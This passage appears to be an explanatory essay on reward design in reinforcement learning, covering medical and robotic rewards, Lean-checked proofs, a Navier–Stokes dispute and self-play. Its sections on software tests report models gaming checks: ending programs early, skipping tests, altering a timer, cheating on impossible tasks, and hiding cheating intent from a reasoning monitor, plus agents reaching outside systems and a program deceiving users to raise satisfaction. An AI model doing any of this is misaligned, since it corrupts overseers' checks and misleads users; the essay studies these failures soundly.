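A tutoring program rewarded for passes also gets credit for pupils who would have passed without it. If the program has to teach whoever arrives, this doesn't change which teaching policy ranks best, because the score without the tutor doesn't depend on how the tutor teaches, and subtracting it from every policy's average leaves the ranking the same. But if the program can influence whom it teaches, the reward can favor the wrong pupils. Suppose one group would pass 90% of the time with or without help, and another would pass 40% of the time without help and 60% with it. The tutor would earn more by teaching the first group, even though it only improves the pass rate of the second.

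Medical programs that learn from past records lack the same comparison. *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm* describes VentAI, a program for setting ventilators that received a reward of +100 if the patient survived 90 days and −100 if not. Trying new settings on patients carried an unknown risk, so the researchers estimated VentAI's performance from records of patients doctors had treated. Their method gives more weight to patients whose doctors chose the settings VentAI would have chosen.

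The number of such patients falls quickly as the number of choices grows. If a doctor and the program agree on half of all choices, they agree on ten in a row for about one in 1,000 patients, or 16 out of 16,500 records. Doctors also have reasons for their choices. If they save an aggressive setting for the sickest patients, patients on that setting will often die even if it helps them. The method can correct for this only if the records include the information the doctors based their choices on.

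A chess program doesn't need such guesses, because its simulator can return to the same position, play a different move and show what follows. AlphaNIST's simulator can do the same with a half-inserted peg, but nobody can return a patient to an earlier state to try a different treatment.

### When a good enough reward will do

One could reasonably reply that few tasks need a perfect reward. Companies train useful recommenders on imperfect measures, and Guo and colleagues' robot learned to assemble parts from a reward based on the position of its gripper. Skalse and colleagues proved that nearly every proxy misranks some policies, but a designer only needs training to produce a good policy.

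The reply holds if the reward stays close enough to the aim, as in the earlier case of corrupted game results. If both are measured on the same scale, and δ is the largest gap between them for any policy that training could reach, then the policy with the highest reward falls short of the best reachable policy by at most 2δ under the aim. Suppose a test for finished assemblies is off by at most 3 percentage points for any reachable policy's success rate, and the best of these policies succeeds 95% of the time. Training that finds the highest reward will then produce a policy that succeeds at least 89% of the time. A factory whose robot now succeeds 40% of the time would improve greatly, but one whose robot already succeeds 92% of the time is not guaranteed any improvement.

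The gap between the reward and the goal has to stay small for the policies that training finds, which may be unlike any the designer has seen. Clicks are a good enough reward for learning that a viewer prefers tennis to cooking, but a poor one for choosing among tennis videos, because some have titles written to attract clicks. In CAST, suppressing extra heartbeats was a poor guide to survival under the treatment that suppressed them best. The gap can also widen as the program improves and reaches new policies.

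The harm a mistake can do also matters. A factory can inspect finished parts and throw away the bad ones, so a reward that fails to penalize some faults does limited damage. A ventilator program's mistakes can kill patients. A recommender's mistakes are each small, but they reach many people, and some may be hard to undo.

A designer rarely knows δ beforehand, so someone has to test the trained policy on the result that matters. This is practical for an assembly robot. At 95% confidence, a robot that succeeds in all 32 of NIST's trials could still have a true success rate as low as 91%, but 59 successes in a row would establish a rate of at least 95%. Checking a ventilator program that lowers deaths by two percentage points would take a trial nearly as large as UK-ROX.

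## Giving other tasks a checkable result

Few tasks outside games have a result as exact as checkmate, but a designer can sometimes replace a task with a version that a program can score. For example, the designer can restate a mathematical question in a formal language or turn a request for software into a set of tests. Engineers call the scoring program a verifier, and they call training on its scores reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Kyars's *What is RLVR?* includes running code and formal validation among the checks that can supply these rewards.

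A good verifier is exact and fast and needs little compute, so it does well on many of the questions listed earlier. But someone still has to turn the aim into something the verifier can check, and any mistake in doing so becomes part of the reward.

### A proof checker as the referee

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small program, checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps. The kernel accepts or rejects a proof regardless of whether the argument is clear or interesting.

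Proving a theorem in Lean resembles a game for one player. The statement is the starting position. A move is a tactic, a command that replaces a goal with simpler ones, and the player wins when no goals remain. To prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n, a first tactic might split the problem into even n and odd n, which leaves two easier goals. Lean computes the new goals exactly. The finished proof covers infinitely many numbers, which testing them one by one could not do.

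Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learns to play this game. It combines a neural network that suggests tactics with a search modelled on AlphaZero's (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*). The reward is −1 for each tactic, so shorter proofs score higher. AlphaZero needs to find only one good move per turn, but when a tactic splits a goal in two, AlphaProof's search has to prove both halves.

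Theorem proving has no opponent to set the difficulty, and people had written too few formal statements to practise on. Hubert and colleagues therefore used a language model to translate problems from ordinary mathematical writing into Lean, which produced 80 million statements, according to Nature Asia (2025). AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them and learned from its successes.

Some of the translations were wrong, but this did little harm in training. The program still gets useful practice from a mistranslated problem, because Lean still checks the proof correctly. The translation matters much more when someone wants a particular problem solved. For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils, people translated the problems into Lean by hand.

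Google DeepMind (2024) reported that AlphaProof and a geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems, which matched the standard of a silver medallist. AlphaProof solved three of them but needed up to three days for a problem, while the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated many variations, some of them easier, and trained on those. Both unsolved problems were in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

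### Proving the wrong statement

A proof checker such as Lean certifies only the statement it receives. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If a programmer leaves out the word "prime", the statement becomes trivial, and Lean will accept a one-line proof. Contradictory assumptions are just as dangerous, because any conclusion follows from them. Lean's conventions can also mislead a mathematician. For example, its subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0.

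These errors are easier to find than errors in a proof. A reviewer only has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, not the proof, which may run to hundreds of pages. A designer can also test a statement by proving consequences it should have, or by asking a second person to formalise the same question independently and then proving the two versions equivalent.

You can't tell which statement is worth proving just by reading carefully. That question became a public dispute in September 2026, when AI solved one of the best-known problems in mathematics.

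### The Navier–Stokes problem with and without a force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves. For a fluid that can't be compressed, with velocity u and pressure p, they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f and div u = 0.

The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. The right side adds up friction (with viscosity ν), pressure and an outside force f, such as gravity. The second equation keeps the volume of the fluid constant. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", with its speed growing without limit in a finite time.

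The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. In the official problem description, *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, Fefferman (2022) asks for a proof of any one of four statements, to give "reasonable leeway to solvers".

| Statement | Where the fluid is | Outside force | What to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of space | None | Every suitable starting flow stays smooth forever |
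| B | A pattern that repeats in space | None | Every suitable starting flow stays smooth forever |
| C | All of space | Any suitable smooth force | Some starting flow and force allow no solution that stays smooth forever |
| D | A pattern that repeats in space | Any suitable smooth force | Some starting flow and force allow no solution that stays smooth forever |

Statements A and C could both be true, although they look like opposites. To refute A, a mathematician must find a breakdown with no outside force. Such a breakdown would also prove C, because zero counts as a smooth force. A proof of C that relies on a specially designed force leaves A open.

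On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that a group of 10,000 AI agents had found a blowup in the Navier-Stokes equations. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the company had checked the proof in Lean. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* adds that the formalisation and checking took 17 hours, and that the proof establishes statements C and D. The fluid in the proof begins at rest and could stay that way without a force, so the blowup depends on the force from the start.

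Many experts had been thinking about the version without an outside force. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett quotes the mathematician Luis Silvestre, who said that the Clay problem was settled but "the most important problem is unsolved". Three other mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method can't work without the force. Diego Córdoba defended the forced version, saying that all known fluids are under some outside force. That is true, but a force like gravity isn't designed to make a fluid blow up.

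Howlett's description of the AI as having exploited a loophole is a little unfair, since Fefferman listed the option openly, and Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years developing the method of building a force that triggers a blowup. The case resembles the pass-adversary's wins at Go, because OpenAI's system met the written rules and the argument was over whether those rules captured what people cared about.

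Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that two months later Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with heavy use of AI, proved that the equations can blow up with no outside force. They took a different approach from OpenAI, first computing an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at ever smaller scales, then proving that an exact solution lies close to it. This proof also has a Lean version. Because Lean accepts both the forced and unforced proofs, a reward based on that check would be the same for each, even though the unforced proof answered a question that mattered far more to most experts.

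Fefferman's own text shows how a small omission can change a statement. In the repeating versions, he required the velocity to repeat from one unit cube to the next, but an erratum had to add the same condition for the pressure. Without that condition, the equations have the solution

u = (t/(1 − t), 0, 0) and p = −x₁/(1 − t)²,

where x₁ is position in the first direction. All the fluid starts at rest, moves in that direction at the same speed everywhere, and reaches infinite speed at time t = 1, with no force and no friction. This doesn't prove D, which requires that no smooth solution exist, because the fluid could also stay at rest. But suppose a programmer formalised the problem as "some solution blows up" and forgot to make the pressure repeat. Lean would accept this short calculation as a complete proof.

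### When solving the problem is the proxy

Even a proof of the right statement may not be what mathematicians want. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration against the race to solve famous problems. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) gives the full text. The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but call solving them "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

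The medallists argue that solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy for advancing understanding. The problem had resisted known methods, so anyone who solved it almost certainly had a new idea, which other mathematicians then explained and simplified until it could go into a textbook. The medallists worry that AI companies will produce true statements faster than people can do this work, and that students will lose the problems on which they develop their skills. In Laidlaw and colleagues' terms, solutions and understanding rose together under the reference policy, which was people doing mathematics, but may no longer do so when a program optimises for solutions alone.

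*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported that mathematicians had learned little from OpenAI's solution. In its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute presents the prize problems as a way to deepen human understanding, which is also the purpose of the medallists' ideal, and hopes that analysis of the proof will do so.

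Tao ranks the November results by how well people have understood them. The first is a proof, written for human readers, that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can also blow up. The next is the unforced Navier–Stokes proof, which still needs a proper write-up. The last is Alpöge's proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a far-reaching conjecture connected with prime numbers. It exists only as an enormous piece of Lean code that an internal AI model generated. When Tao wrote, mathematicians were still trying to verify it and extract the proof's strategy.

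Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks the objection will become less convincing over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he points out that mathematicians already build on theorems they haven't fully absorbed, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof fills thousands of pages. In the second response, M. Levent Doğan agrees that mathematics is about understanding but blames the profession's own incentives. Doğan argues that universities and journals had long rewarded producing papers, so AI companies were optimising a proxy that mathematicians had chosen themselves.

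Nguyen's point weakens the claim that unexplained proofs are worthless, since a true theorem is useful to anyone who needs it. But a proof checker still doesn't measure understanding. A designer could reward shorter proofs, as AlphaProof's reward does, but a short Lean proof can be harder to follow than a long one. Understanding is a fact about the person reading the proof, and measuring it involves the same difficulties as testing what pupils know.

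### Rewards from software tests

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. To train a language model on programming, a designer can give it a task, run tests on the code it writes, and give a reward of 1 if every test passes. Tests are quick and require no human judgement, but they check far less than a proof does. A program that sorts names should work for every list, but the tests might cover only twenty.

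Suppose a program gives the wrong output for 1% of inputs. It will pass 50 randomly chosen tests with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. More tests would soon expose the error. But tests give much less protection if the model writing the program can read them, because it can write code that looks up the expected answers and does nothing useful with any other input. The model may also be able to edit the tests, which are often files on the same computer. If it can, the argument that a game has no loopholes doesn't apply, because the model can change how its work is judged.

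Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, saw this happen while training a model at OpenAI. The model learned two tricks that worked across many tasks. One ended the program before all the tests had run, which the scoring system counted as success. The other made the testing software skip tests. A second model, used to detect such tricks, caught 95% of them when given the first model's written reasoning, but only 60% when given just its actions.

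Finished models also cheat on tests. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) on a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 (0.7%) on a larger and more varied set of software tasks. METR thought this was probably because o3 could see the scoring code in the research tasks. In one case, o3 had to make a program run faster and instead changed how the computer measured time. When METR asked o3 whether the user had wanted a solution of this kind, o3 answered no in all ten trials.

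These counts depend on someone recognising each trick. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by changing the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. A model that follows the instructions must fail the tests, so the pass rate directly measures cheating.

| Condition, for tasks from real software projects | GPT-5's cheating rate |
|---|---|
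| One expected answer changed to a wrong one | 76% |
| Two tests that contradict each other | 54% |
| Two tests that contradict each other, with an option to stop and alert a person | 9% |

Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero, but it also takes away feedback that an honest programmer would use. Models probably cheat less often in ordinary work than on these impossible tasks, because ordinary work usually has an honest solution. Giving the model an acceptable way to give up removed most of the cheating, which shows that the model's options matter as well as the reward.

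Code can also pass its tests without any trick and still not be good enough. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked software maintainers to review AI-written changes that had passed their projects' tests, and the maintainers would have rejected about half. Maintainers want code that other people can read and that doesn't break anything else, and the tests covered only part of that.

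Designers can keep the tests on a separate machine, add new ones after the model has finished, and have people inspect a sample of the code. They also need to separate the model from outside computer systems, because in 2026 AI agents from several companies reached such systems while pursuing the goals of their tests.

### Self-play for language models

A verifier supplies the result but not a stream of problems of the right difficulty. Researchers have tried to get these problems from self-play, either by having a language model play games against itself or by having it set problems for itself.

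*SPIRAL* (Liu, Guertler and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on Kuhn poker, a three-card game in which each player receives one card and then bets. The model played both sides and was rewarded only for the result of the game. One side can have an advantage from its position, so the training compared each result with the average for that side. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning.

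Training on poker alone raised the model's scores by 8.6% on mathematics tests and 8.4% on general reasoning tests. These gains were larger than those from training it to imitate 25,000 games by an expert player. The researchers suggest that the model picked up habits useful in both settings, such as working through cases one at a time and calculating expected values. A model that had already had extensive training in reasoning gained only 2.0% on average from the same method.

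Winning at Kuhn poker is a perfectly specified goal, but the researchers were using it as a proxy for better reasoning. The reward would have been the same if the model had learned only to bluff well. The only evidence that it learned more than that comes from the separate tests.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) brought the practice closer to the aim in *Absolute Zero*. One model both set and solved problems about short computer programs. Each problem hid one of three things: the program, its input or its output. The solver had to supply the missing part, and the computer checked the answer by running the code. If the solver succeeded in a fraction s of its attempts, the reward for setting the problem was

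r = 1 − s if s > 0, and r = 0 if s = 0.

The reward is zero for a problem that the solver always or never gets right. Otherwise, it is highest for problems that the solver rarely gets right. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the reward is 0.875, compared with 0.5 for a problem solved half the time. AlphaNIST's rule for choosing starting positions instead favoured those solved half the time.

This training used no problems written by people. A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 specialised for code improved by 5.0 percentage points on programming tests and 15.2 points on mathematics tests. Larger models gained more, with an average improvement across both kinds of test of 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for the one with 7 billion and 13.2 for one with 14 billion.

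Both experiments need a stricter comparison, because Qwen models can improve at mathematics without a meaningful reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards, and its score on a mathematics test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards often did nothing for models from other families. Training apparently brought out skills the Qwen model already had. Some of the gains from self-play may have the same source, and Absolute Zero's smaller improvement with a Llama model, 3.2 points, fits this explanation. A convincing test would train one copy of a model with self-play and another with random rewards, then compare their scores.

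The computer can check that a problem is valid and that an answer is correct, but the problem-setter's reward also uses difficulty as a stand-in for whether the problem is worth learning from. Predicting the output of a program that multiplies two long numbers is hard, and the solver will occasionally get it right, so setting such a problem earns a high reward, even though practising it may teach the solver very little. AlphaZero didn't have this flaw, because every game it played was an instance of the task it was learning.

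### Learning from results in the world

Many aims have no formal version. David Silver and Richard Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that programs can learn to achieve these aims from what happens in the world. They call a reward "grounded" if it comes from the consequences of an action. For example, a person's rating of a cake recipe is grounded if they have eaten the cake, but not if they have only read the recipe.

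Silver and Sutton mainly argue that learning from raters who judge plans in advance limits a program's capability, because it can't discover a plan that is better than the raters realise. For example, experts of the time would have marked TD-Gammon's rejection of slotting as a mistake. Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to build AI that learns from its own experience. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, notes that it had no product as of June.

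Many signals could serve as a reward, such as heart rates, exam results, profits and carbon dioxide levels, so someone has to choose among them. Silver and Sutton propose to let the user choose in general terms. If a user asked to get fitter, a neural network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps walked into a reward for the program, and adjust the combination according to how satisfied the user was. If the program began to pursue its goal in a harmful way, people would show concern, and the network would change the reward. Silver and Sutton expect that people could often correct a wrong reward step by step in this way, though they don't claim that it guarantees good behaviour.

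Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). The choice of reward worries him because he thinks this kind of learning could produce very capable programs. A program rewarded for a user's satisfaction can earn more reward by being helpful, but also by deceiving the user or gaining control over the feedback. Byrnes argues that nobody knows how to write a reward that makes a highly capable learner care about people's welfare, and that Silver and Sutton's proposal does not solve this problem.

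The fitness program shows where Byrnes disagrees with Silver and Sutton. Suppose it learns that shaking the phone adds to the step count. The user notices and complains, and the reward changes, just as Silver and Sutton expect. Now suppose it learns that reassuring messages raise the user's satisfaction as much as better health does. The user has no reason to complain, so nothing corrects the reward. Silver and Sutton's proposal works only if people's feedback still reflects what they want while a capable program is influencing them. Byrnes denies that it will, because the program can learn to influence the feedback too. Grounding the reward in real consequences doesn't settle the disagreement, because the user's satisfaction is a real consequence even when deception produces it.

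YouTube repeatedly corrected its measures, which gives Silver and Sutton some support. But the recommender could not anticipate those changes or argue against them, so the case is weak evidence about a program that could.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues' coding experiment bears more directly on the disagreement. They found that the model's written reasoning revealed its cheating, so they penalised reasoning that mentioned an intention to cheat. Under strong training pressure, the model continued to cheat but stopped mentioning it, so its reasoning no longer revealed the problem. The researchers could still detect it because they had other ways to check whether the code worked. A user who relies on a program for advice about health or money may have no such check.
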